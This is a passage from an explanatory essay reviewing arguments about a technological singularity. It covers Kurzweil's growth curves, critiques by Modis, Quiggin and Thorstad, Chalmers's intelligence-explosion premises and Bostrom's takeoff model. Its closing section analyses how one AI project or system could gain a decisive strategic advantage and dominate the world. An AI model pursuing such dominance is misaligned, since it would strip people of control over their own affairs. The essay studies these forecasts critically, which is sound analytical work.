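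In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and seemed not to have read the 2005 book. He also argued that the brain is simpler than it looks. The genome contains the brain's design, and after compression it holds only about 50 million bytes, so most of the brain's apparent complexity must come from repeating a few patterns. This limits how long a description of the design has to be, but it is much weaker evidence about how long scientists would take to find that description, which was Allen and Greaves's point.

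Kurzweil's conclusion has held up better than his preferred method. Developers built today's models by training large neural networks on huge amounts of text, not from brain scans or a finished theory of the brain. This approach is close to the first of his two ways and to the third option on Allen and Greaves's list. Training also made hardware matter more directly than either side had described. A developer who trains a larger network on more data gets new abilities without first working out how to program them, so more computing power did produce some of the software. The complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, but AI progress has depended on neuroscience much less than both sides assumed.

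### Modis and the larger S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts technology by fitting S-curves, objected to the exponential itself. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, starts from the logistic equation, in which growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to what is left to grow:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost identical to an exponential, so a good exponential fit to past data cannot rule out a ceiling. Modis calculates that the two curves differ by 15% only once growth has reached about 13% of its ceiling.

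Modis argues that replacing old technologies with new ones does not prevent growth from eventually levelling off, because a series of small S-curves can itself form a larger one. He cites the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries and then ended. Kurzweil accepted that physical limits exist but answered that computing will not approach them in this century. Fisher and Severini report Kurzweil's view that he and Modis disagree only about how long the curves take to level off.

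The dispute is therefore only about timing. In 2012 Modis expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise by less than a factor of eight before it stopped growing. Kurzweil cared about computing per dollar, which can also improve without adding transistors to a chip. At the long-run rate that Genewein and colleagues report, about 1.5 times a year, it would have grown nearly 300-fold between 2012 and 2026.

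In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the number of internet users and concluded that the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini put the current figure at about 92% and still rising. Modis had allowed for a second wave of growth after a pause of about a decade, but if a new S-curve can always start after one ends, his forecasts of saturation are much weaker evidence against Kurzweil. Fisher and Severini add that a logistic curve suits a percentage, which cannot exceed 100, but that nobody knows of any such maximum for the history of technology.

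Modis and Kurzweil also disagreed over a list of milestones. Modis had gathered 302 turning points from about fifteen timelines, ranging from the Big Bang to the internet, and grouped them into 28 milestones. Kurzweil used them near the start of his 2005 book to show that important events come ever closer together. Modis assumed that all 28 were equally important and defined importance as the change a milestone introduces multiplied by the time until the next one. By that definition, milestones that are closer together automatically count as faster change. An exponential curve fitted to the results predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, then one every six days by 2022, and infinite change within another year. The logistic curve predicted the next milestone in 2033 and the one after that in 2078.

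In an update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported that the milestones due by 2018 had not appeared. The exponential has clearly failed as a forecast of this list, but it is harder to say whether the logistic has succeeded. Modis suggests that its milestone for 2033 could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and related fields, and an admirer of Kurzweil could say that the cluster has come early. The data are weak evidence for either man's view. Modis admits that he supplied the dates for one timeline himself, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that one source was a biology professor's class assignment. He also raises the possibility that there has been no acceleration at all, and that milestones seem to crowd toward the present only because people remember recent events better than distant ones.

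### A law of history

Fisher and Severini trace how Kurzweil expanded the law across his books, from a pattern in computer hardware to "the ultimate story of our world", a steady growth of order that began with the Big Bang. On this account the singularity is humanity's "destiny", and afterward intelligence spreads from Earth until it fills the universe. Many critics have called this religion presented as science. The systems theorist Graeme Donald Snooks accused Kurzweil of unscientific historicism, the belief that history follows a law that can be used to predict its course.

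Henry Adams had already made a similar extrapolation from the growth of coal, and by 1909 he was predicting that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal then followed an S-curve. According to Modis's account of energy use, it was the world's main energy source until oil overtook it around 1950. Kurzweil could reply that this is how one technology succeeds another, but the shift from coal to oil did not make Adams's predicted date correct.

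Kurzweil's chart of 49 machines is a measurement, so the charge of cosmic purpose does not undermine it. His confidence that another method will always be ready when the current one runs out is more vulnerable. A trend in computing cannot guarantee that, so he relied on the claim that evolutionary processes accelerate by nature. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, criticized how Kurzweil used this claim in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). When neuroscientists said that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to reverse-engineer a brain by 2029, Kurzweil answered that the acceleration of technology would remove the obstacles. He could give the same answer to any technical objection, however sound.

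### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin granted the trend in computing and asked how it would affect everything else. His *Singularity draft review* (2005) begins by noting that Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time. He thought technological change had become very slow outside computing and communications.

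Quiggin described two ways in which a thousandfold fall in the price of computing could play out over twenty years. In the first, people might do mostly what they do now, at almost no cost. Computing would then shrink toward nothing as a share of the economy, and growth would depend on sectors where productivity rises slowly. In the second, digital methods might take over one sector after another, as they had in music and photography, and each sector would start to improve at the pace of computing. This had already happened in communications, where productivity growth jumped from 4 or 5% a year to about 70% around 1990. A few years of growth at that rate across the economy would make most economic calculations irrelevant, even if it fell short of Kurzweil's singularity.

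Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, meaning how strongly people respond to a lower price. If computing gets 10% cheaper and people buy so much more that total spending rises, elasticity is above one and computing takes a growing share of the economy. If elasticity is below one, the share falls. Familiar growth of about 3% a year continues only if elasticity stays very close to one, which economists call a knife-edge condition. Quiggin thought it might stay there. Steady improvements in weather forecasting require exponentially more computation, and if most problems are like that, even exponential progress in hardware would bring only steady gains.

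Growth has stayed on the knife-edge since. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that American growth kept to its trend from 2002 to 2024, exceeding 3.5% only in 2004 and 2021, and that Kurzweil himself acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book. (Modis, who had expected American growth to decline steadily from 2013, does no better on this evidence.)

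Quiggin reissued the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with a subtitle comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away. The review dates from 2005, so it contains no evidence about the AI of 2026 to support the new title. A month later he posted it again as *The singularity and the knife-edge* and applied its argument to the present. He wrote that if superintelligent agents arrive, AI will grow fast enough to take over the economy. If AI transforms coding and mathematics but not most other work, society will still benefit, but investors will lose most of the money they have put into data centers. He found the second outcome a bit more plausible but said that no one could be sure.

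### How much came from knowledge and how much from money

Recent data can be used to separate the parts of Kurzweil's model. Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends to get the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Computing per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. Over the past decade, spending on AI hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and algorithms have needed about a third as much computing each year as the year before to reach the same performance. Together, these trends increase effective compute by a factor of about 11 a year, which they round down to 10.

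| Source of growth | Per year | Over ten years | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.5 times | 58 times | 17% |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5 times | 9,500 times | 38% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | 59,000 times | 45% |
| Combined | 11 times | 32 billion times | 100% |

The three factors multiply, so the shares in the last column are calculated from their logarithms. The shares are rough, and some estimates put algorithmic progress at a factor of 6 a year, which would lower spending's share to about 29%.

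Kurzweil plotted computing per dollar, which has grown more slowly than he forecast. Growth of 1.5 times a year over six decades is an ordinary exponential, as in his first pair of equations. His double exponential required the rate to keep rising, to about 2.2 times a year by 2026. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a critical essay, reports that by Kurzweil's own data, $1,000 in 2023 bought about a hundredth of the computing he had forecast. At the slower rate, computing per dollar would reach his 2023 forecast about eleven years late.

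AI advanced before hardware became cheap because companies bought large amounts of expensive hardware. When spending grows 2.5 times a year, it rises about a hundredfold in five years, enough to buy the same amount of computing at a hundred times the price. Kurzweil had asked when a brain's worth of computing would cost as much as a personal computer, about $1,000, but a company training one model for millions of customers can spend far more.

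Kurzweil's model includes money, as N, so he could fairly say that he predicted rising investment. But he assumed the growth in N, and it cannot continue for long at its recent pace. An annual outlay of $100 billion that grew 2.5 times a year would exceed the output of the world economy within eight years. If spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute about 4.5 times a year, and the growth that now takes one year would take about 19 months. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even at 4 times a year, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Exponential growth would therefore continue after the investment boom, at a lower rate, provided that algorithms kept improving as fast.

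That condition is uncertain, because algorithmic progress also depends on money. Kurzweil counted better algorithms as part of W, and they fit his picture of knowledge building on knowledge, since most of the gains come from many small improvements that add up. But in the same decade, companies paid for unprecedented numbers of researchers and amounts of computing for their experiments. The 38% in the table is therefore better read as the minimum contribution of money. No one has measured how much of the remainder came from computers helping people make discoveries, which is the loop at the center of Kurzweil's equations, and how much came from hiring more researchers.

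## The argument that intelligence would feed on itself

Kurzweil's curve rises because people use each generation of tools to build the next. Good's argument needs no historical trend, only one machine that is good enough at designing machines. It takes up a few lines of his 1965 paper, and in numbered form it looks like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
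2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. The machines it designs can do the same in turn.
5. So once people build one such machine, an intelligence explosion follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

The first line is a definition, the second is close to a truism, and the third follows from them. Good did not spell out the fourth, but he thought the explosion would "unquestionably" happen. Chalmers (2010) spells it out in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first machine, and it is a better designer than they are, then it can design a machine better than any they could, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each later machine.

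This shows that each machine can be better than the last, but not how much better, and a series can rise at every step without passing a certain level. A smaller gap is that Good compared the machine with "any man however clever", but large teams design computers, and a machine that outdid every member of a team might still not outdo the team. That matters less if the machine's owners can run a thousand copies of it.

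### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers set the argument out formally so that anyone who rejected the conclusion could see which premise they had to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step of the argument assumes that no "defeater" gets in the way:

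1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he claimed much less than Vinge or Kurzweil. In 2010 he thought there was a better than even chance of human-level AI before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

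A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers excluded other obstacles to a singularity, because counting them all would make the argument's conclusion almost empty. The argument therefore survives a government ban on the research but fails if better machines turn out to be too hard to design. He considered motivation the most likely defeater. People might decide against building AI+, or an AI+ might see that creating a successor was not in its interests. When he discussed this at the US military academy at West Point, cadets and staff generally agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would make it more likely that a foreign power built it first.

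Chalmers gives two main arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. A critic can reply that the brain depends on something no one can simulate, or that evolution was extraordinarily lucky. Chalmers finds neither reply very plausible, though he does not consider the matter closed.

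The second premise depends on how people reach human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. In 2010 Chalmers thought no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. Developers now build the leading models by machine learning, which makes the premise more plausible than it was when he wrote.

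### The proportionality thesis

The explosion comes from the third premise. Chalmers bases this premise on his "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people build an AI 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, the AI is also at least 10% better at designing intelligent systems, so it can build a system 10% more intelligent than itself, and that system can do the same. After 49 generations, intelligence would be more than a hundred times the human starting point.

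Chalmers also describes how this could fail. The first 10% gain might lead to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total is then

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

Each machine in this series is better than its designer, as Good's reasoning requires, but none is more than about 21% above the starting level.

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Ceiling |
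|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% … | 2.6 times the start | 13,800 times | None |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 1.33 times | 1.67 times | None |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | 1.21 times |

In the middle row, the gains shrink to a half, a third, a quarter of the first one, and so on. Intelligence again has no ceiling, but it would take about 620 generations to double. An explosion therefore also requires the gains to stay large over many generations, and the definitions of intelligence and design don't establish whether they will.

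Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which each generation of machines takes less time to produce than the last. He credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that AIs doing computer research double the speed of computers in every two years of their own working time. Once they run on the faster computers, the next doubling takes one calendar year, the one after that six months, and the infinite series is complete after four years. The laws of physics would stop the doublings at some point, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once the cycle could get no shorter. Chalmers argues that even if intelligence rose only a little, speed could still matter, since a system 21% more intelligent than people and running a thousand times as fast would have some of the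 effects of an intelligence explosion.

The thesis also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. For example, repeated gains of 10% on one scale become equal steps on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a smaller percentage of the growing total. "Proportionate" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies what the numbers count. Chalmers also notes that his argument needs the thesis to hold only for one type of AI over a limited number of generations, perhaps a hundred.

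He gives only brief evidence that it does hold. He expects a 10% increase in intelligence-related abilities to lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, which would make the next increase larger than 10%. He adds that a fairly small difference in design ability seems to lead to a large difference in what gets designed. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, compared with an average human, who designs nothing of importance.

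### Thorstad's challenge

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants Chalmers, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human level. He disputes that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He uses world population to show how such growth can end. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would flatten out at around 11 billion by 2100.

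Thorstad first argues that a long period of exponential or hyperbolic growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim and so needs extraordinary evidence. Showing that such growth is physically possible is far from enough. The strength of this argument depends on what counts as ordinary. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of the paper replies that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the very long run, and that expecting an old pattern to continue is not extraordinary. Recent experience gives that reply little support, since American growth has not sped up in recent decades. Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in a 2022 working paper, but used the somewhat more cautious "undersupported" in the published version.

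### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch, and each later one takes longer. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one by the 2000s.

His main evidence is a study by four economists, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measure

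research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

The growth rate might be that of crop yields, chip density or the productivity of the whole economy. To get the effective number of researchers, they divide research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers. If research productivity stayed constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep exponential growth going forever. Everywhere the economists looked, it was falling. The working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), gives these figures:

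| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | 5.1% | 41-fold fall in total; research effort rose 23-fold while growth slowed |
| Density of computer chips, 1971 to 2014 | 6.8% | 18-fold fall in total; research effort rose 18-fold while growth held at 35% a year |
| Crop seeds | About 5% | Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat |
| Treatment of cancer and heart disease | About 5% | Measured by the fall in deaths |
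| Individual firms | About 10% | Fell in more than 85% of the firms studied |

The whole-economy figure includes growth from new technologies and still shows a fall in research productivity, so new technologies have not made up for declining returns in older ones. For chips, the size of the fall depends on whose spending one counts. It ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold for the industry as a whole, and reaches 347-fold for Intel alone, which was a tiny company in 1971. The main risk of error is that records miss some early research, which would exaggerate the decline, so the economists included firms that have since disappeared.

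The finding is solid, but it is easy to read too much into it. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a proportional improvement, and they remark that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Chip density doubled 21 or 22 times between 1971 and 2014, so an 18-fold rise in effort means that each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before (about 31% using the Intel figure). Companies had to hire more people to do the extra research, because a denser chip does not produce more engineers.

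If the engineers were programs, each doubling could supply up to twice as much research labor, while the next doubling would need only 14% more. That next doubling would take about fourteen months instead of two years, and the one after it would be quicker still. These assumptions favor an explosion, since chip factories take years to build and twice the computing does not reliably give twice the research. But the calculation shows that progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find. The commenter on the *Summary* makes the same point more generally, saying that in many coherent models the research output of AI grows faster than the difficulty of improving it. Thorstad acknowledges in the paper that several models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity. He is right that AI would face falling returns too, because they come from the problem and not the researcher.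 But the comparison also requires the rate at which better AI adds to research, and we cannot get that rate from the historical record.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part allows. Thorstad takes this point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, and it has a simple formula. Suppose that AI makes nine-tenths of the work of AI research s times faster and cannot speed up the rest. Then

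overall speed-up = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

If nine tenths of research work goes 10 times faster and the rest doesn't speed up, research as a whole goes 5.3 times faster. If the nine tenths goes 100 times faster, research as a whole goes 9.2 times faster, and no further speedup of that portion can get the total past 10. Thorstad expects some parts of research to be hard to speed up. Some algorithms may already be close to the best possible, and better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight.

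Thorstad writes that even one bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion, but in his own example, where a tenth of the process cannot be sped up, the whole process still becomes up to ten times faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the twentieth century at ten times the pace. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had twenty minutes to decide how to reply to Khrushchev. Bottlenecks are therefore a strong objection to a takeoff within days and a much weaker one to a takeoff within years. The strength of the objection depends on the size of the part that cannot be sped up, and the tenth in Thorstad's example is only an assumption.

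Thorstad uses Moore's law to argue that growth runs into limits set by energy, capital and the laws of physics. Denser chips are hard to keep cool, new chip plants cost billions of dollars, and the best transistors are only about ten atoms wide. Engineers may find a way around each obstacle, but progress slows while they look for it. Chalmers accepted that limits exist but saw little reason to think that humans are near them, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach them. Both could be right, because the limits could be far above human level and progress towards them could still be slow. In AI, spending and better algorithms have driven more of the recent growth in effective compute than Moore's law has, though limits on energy and capital would affect spending too.

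### Intelligence that lags behind its inputs

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially and performance only linearly. Quiggin had said much the same about weather forecasts in 2005. Thorstad also points out that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, and he doubts anyone would claim that they did.

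The result for games depends on the scale used to measure ability. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A program whose rating rises linearly therefore has exponentially rising odds of winning. Whether its ability has grown linearly or exponentially depends on which measure is used, and Chalmers admitted that this choice could decide whether his thesis holds. There is no such easy conversion between scales for weather forecasts or oil reservoirs.

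Thorstad can fairly apply this point to anyone who predicts a machine a thousand times as intelligent as a human. They should say what they are measuring, and why a system that scored so high would be so good at designing AI or so powerful in the world. If their measure rises automatically with the number of transistors, it has already increased by a factor of millions without such consequences.

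### The evidence from Turing and from Moore's law

Thorstad has two objections to the example of Turing. First, it is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made and returns were high. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Chalmers could restate the example purely in terms of design ability, but then it is unclear that the gap between Turing and an average person was small, or that the machines Turing designed could design anything. Both objections are convincing. One unquantified comparison between two people cannot support a rule meant to hold over dozens of generations of machines.

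Bostrom's more detailed case for an explosion requires that recalcitrance, his word for how hard it is to make a system more intelligent by a given amount, stays low while the design effort is high. Thorstad finds five reasons in *Superintelligence* for expecting low recalcitrance. Three describe plausible improvements, namely quick refinements to the first brain emulation, larger stores of knowledge and more hardware. Thorstad replies that Bostrom never shows that these gains would be large or lasting enough. An AI might absorb the whole Library of Congress, for example, but humanity already has that library, and it has "only taken us so far". This reply is a little quick, since no one has read more than a small fraction of the library. The other two reasons are that a single software insight might suffice, and that an AI might apply its general reasoning to its own design. Thorstad considers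 these restatements of the conclusion.

His most damaging criticism is that Bostrom was wrong to suppose that computer systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months under a roughly constant design effort. Doubling at constant effort would mean that improvement gets easier as systems get better. But Bloom and colleagues found that the effort rose 18-fold in the case of chips, so the history Bostrom appealed to shows improvement getting harder.

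### Counting researchers instead of intelligence

Thorstad's critics now mostly ask how much research AI can do, instead of trying to prove that intelligence breeds intelligence. The commenter on the *Summary* argues that investment in AI research lowers the price of a researcher-year of AI work, and that if the price falls fast enough, each round of research pays for a larger one. This avoids the problem of scale, since twice as many computers could run twice as many AI researchers even if none of them was any cleverer. The commenter admits that the argument does not establish that machines will be orders of magnitude smarter than people. If the argument is right, though, AI would do orders of magnitude more intellectual labor than people, which may have much the same practical effect.

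The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, who estimate that AI's cognitive labor is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. AI's growth adds little to the total while AI does a small share of the work, then suddenly adds a lot. If, for example, AI did 1% of all research and its contribution grew tenfold a year while the human contribution grew by 5%, total research effort would rise by 14% in the first year and 84% in the second, then more than quintuple in the third. Bloom and colleagues found that increasing research effort by about 7% a year was enough to keep Moore's law going.

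No human workforce has ever grown like that, so past research is a poor guide to what would happen. But the estimate has weak points. Much of the growth in AI labor comes from rising spending, which cannot keep increasing at its recent pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse also count efficiency gains as additional labor. These include a threefold yearly improvement from techniques applied after a model's main training, a figure that the AI company Anthropic estimated informally.

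The calculation also assumes that a copy of an AI researcher is worth as much as another researcher. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) adopt this as their default in *Rebooting the singularity*. A commenter on the forum where they announced the paper objected that every human researcher brings different ideas and training, while copies are identical. One of the two authors replied by imagining Ava, a talented engineer at a leading laboratory. A company that hires more engineers picks from a limited pool, so new hires are on average less and less able, but every copy of Ava is as good as the original and can learn new things. The commenter granted this for a few copies, but argued that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots and lose the disagreements that science depends on. Neither had data on how research output grows with the number of copies, and the answer could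 well differ between running thousands of small experiments and choosing which experiments to run.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also make a broader reply, distinguishing a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one and arguing that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. Similarly, according to the abstract of a talk called *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but self-improvement could still bring changes that matter for safety in a short time. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend the strong version too, with a mathematical model and estimates of the returns to software research. In such models, growth accelerates by itself if the returns are above 1. After a reader spotted a misplaced decimal point, one of the paper's 90% ranges ran from 0.82 to 2.42, so growth might or might not accelerate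 by itself.

Several parts of the original argument have survived this debate. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, a better designer can make a better machine, and there is no obvious reason why AI built by machine learning would stop at human level. Thorstad can accept all three. The claim that gains in intelligence *always* bring proportionate gains in design ability has held up much less well, and Chalmers had already said that his argument could work with a weaker one. Whether AI++ would follow AI+ now depends on how quickly AI research gets harder, how much of it AI can take over, and how much each additional copy contributes, all of which can be measured.

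It also depends on how much growth an explosion requires. One reader of the *Summary* asked why the growth had to be "sustained", since a few days of it might be enough. Thorstad answered that a short burst would resemble the growth of world population since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. He allowed that a few sudden leaps could also lead to superintelligence, but said that this argument would no longer rely on self-improvement. For the reader, the break comes when humans are no longer the smartest agents in the world and no longer control their own fate. A feedback loop that stopped after a few doublings would fall far short of Chalmers's comparison with the mouse, but it might take AI past that point.

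## Bostrom's fast takeoff and the single winner

A feedback loop might carry AI past human level in an afternoon, or it might take a century. Bostrom spent two chapters of *Superintelligence* on the speed of this transition because he thought it would largely determine whether one project ends up running the world.

Bostrom measures the takeoff from the point when a machine matches a representative adult who has the internet and the other aids available in a developed country in 2014. The takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of humanity. Between these points there may be a "crossover", after which the system does most of the work of improving itself.

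| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do during it | Projects taking off at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try one policy after another, negotiate treaties, train experts | Probably several |
| Moderate | Months or years | Use existing institutions, with no time to build new ones | One or several |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Carry out plans they had made beforehand | Almost certainly one |

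No change of this size has ever happened in days or even years. The Industrial Revolution took decades and the Agricultural Revolution took centuries or longer, so Bostrom accepted that the base rate for a fast or moderate takeoff is zero. He still thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, but a moderate takeoff can last for years, so his conclusion was weaker than the phrase "fast takeoff" suggests.

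### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom put the speed of a takeoff into one formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort that goes into a system, whether from the project's own staff, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving the system. It can fall as well as rise, as in a jigsaw puzzle, where the edges are easy, the middle is hard and the last pieces are easy again. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, rebuilt the argument in ten steps in *Superintelligence 6* and marked the formula as true by definition. Any prediction therefore has to come from further claims about how effort and difficulty change near human level.

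Bostrom thought that improving people or their institutions was hard going. Better diets have already brought most of their gains, anyone who selects embryos for intelligence has to wait for the children to grow up, and an enormous effort to make organizations more efficient yields perhaps a couple of percent a year. He expected machines near human level to be easier to improve, for three main reasons:

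- *A missing insight.* If programmers lack only one idea, the machine could go from below human level to far above it as soon as somebody has the idea.
- *Available content.* Bostrom imagined an AI that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at the speed of software that processes 500 million web pages. Within weeks it could know much more than any human being.
- *Spare hardware.* If the first such program ran on a personal computer, its owners could scale it up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. Custom chips might add another factor of ten or a hundred.

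Bostrom called an unused stock of hardware or content an "overhang". He also described how a system could improve without anyone noticing. An AI might solve problems with specialized tricks while also having a general reasoning ability that is still worse than the tricks. Programmers could improve the reasoning for years with no effect on the system's results. Once the reasoning overtook the tricks, the same effort would suddenly produce rapid gains.

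Several readers found these reasons weak. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why an AI that could read that fast would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. The same objection applies to cheap hardware, since a project that could gain from more computers would have bought them earlier. Another commenter suggested that weaker systems might be unable to read at all, or that the right algorithm might do nothing until it suddenly works, but admitted that this only moves the unexplained jump elsewhere. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls the single missing insight "grossly implausible", given sixty years of slow and steady progress in AI and the complexity of human intelligence.

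The objectors were right about content. Developers train their models on a large part of the internet from the start, so little of it is left for a human-level system to discover. The hardware overhang partly remains, because the computers that train a model can then run a great many copies of it. Bostrom had already written that the first human-level system might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers, which nobody could cheaply multiply by a thousand, and he gave this as one reason not to rule out a slow takeoff.

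### Constant and falling recalcitrance

Bostrom worked through two cases. In the first, the AI does all the work of improving itself, so optimization power equals its intelligence I, and recalcitrance is a constant k:

dI/dt = I/k, so I = Ae^(t/k)

This is exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 0.69k. Bostrom thought the doubling time might be only seconds if the improvements were all in software, and longer if each one required new chips or factories.

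In the second case recalcitrance falls. Bostrom supposed that before the crossover people put in a constant effort c and that the system doubles in capability every 18 months. That requires recalcitrance to fall as 1/I:

dI/dt = c ÷ (1/I) = cI

At the crossover, the AI contributes as much as everybody else put together. Total effort is then c + I, and

dI/dt = (c + I)I

This is hyperbolic growth. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and the next three take about 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. Capability has grown a thousandfold just before month 18, when it becomes infinite in the equation. Bostrom expected physical limits to take effect before then, and he offered both cases only as illustrations.

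The hyperbolic result assumes that constant effort produces steady doublings, the reading of Moore's law that Thorstad disputed. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, then dI/dt = I/I, which is constant, and the AI's intelligence grows linearly even though the AI does all the work of improving itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that growth toward infinity is harder to get than recent models borrowed from economics suggest.

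A takeoff can also be fast while recalcitrance rises, if effort rises faster. Bostrom expected effort to grow in two phases, first as success attracted money and researchers, and later as the AI itself did most of the work. *Superintelligence 6* questions both phases. Grace looked for a case in which funding had changed abruptly and chose renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply in the early 1980s. She found surprisingly little sign of the extra money in measures of technical progress, some of which were almost straight lines.

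For the second phase, Grace asked how close an ordinary company is to a crossover. Suppose Google makes web search 10% faster and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. To get a strong feedback loop, Google would have to improve nearly everything its employees depend on. Grace considered this the most controversial part of Bostrom's argument, which needs either a crossover close to human level or something else that produces explosive growth before it.

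An AI company is much nearer to a crossover than a search company is, because its product can write the code and run the experiments that go into the next version. This has made Bostrom's loop easier to picture since 2014, though it does not show how strong the loop is.

### From a lead to a singleton

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one project or system dominate the world. Bostrom argued that a fast takeoff would probably produce one, because the first project would finish before the second had begun. He looked at six military and space technologies of the twentieth century to judge how far apart rivals usually are. The second country to launch a person into space did so one month after the first, and the gaps for satellites and intercontinental missiles were about four months. The gap was 49 months for the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union built after the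 United States, and 60 months for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Gaps of months to a few years are longer than a fast takeoff but shorter than a slow one.

Even in a moderate takeoff, a lead of this size could be enough to give one project overwhelming superiority. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If one project starts six months before its rival, their takeoffs overlap for six months, but the rival is still three months short of the crossover when the leader reaches strong superintelligence.

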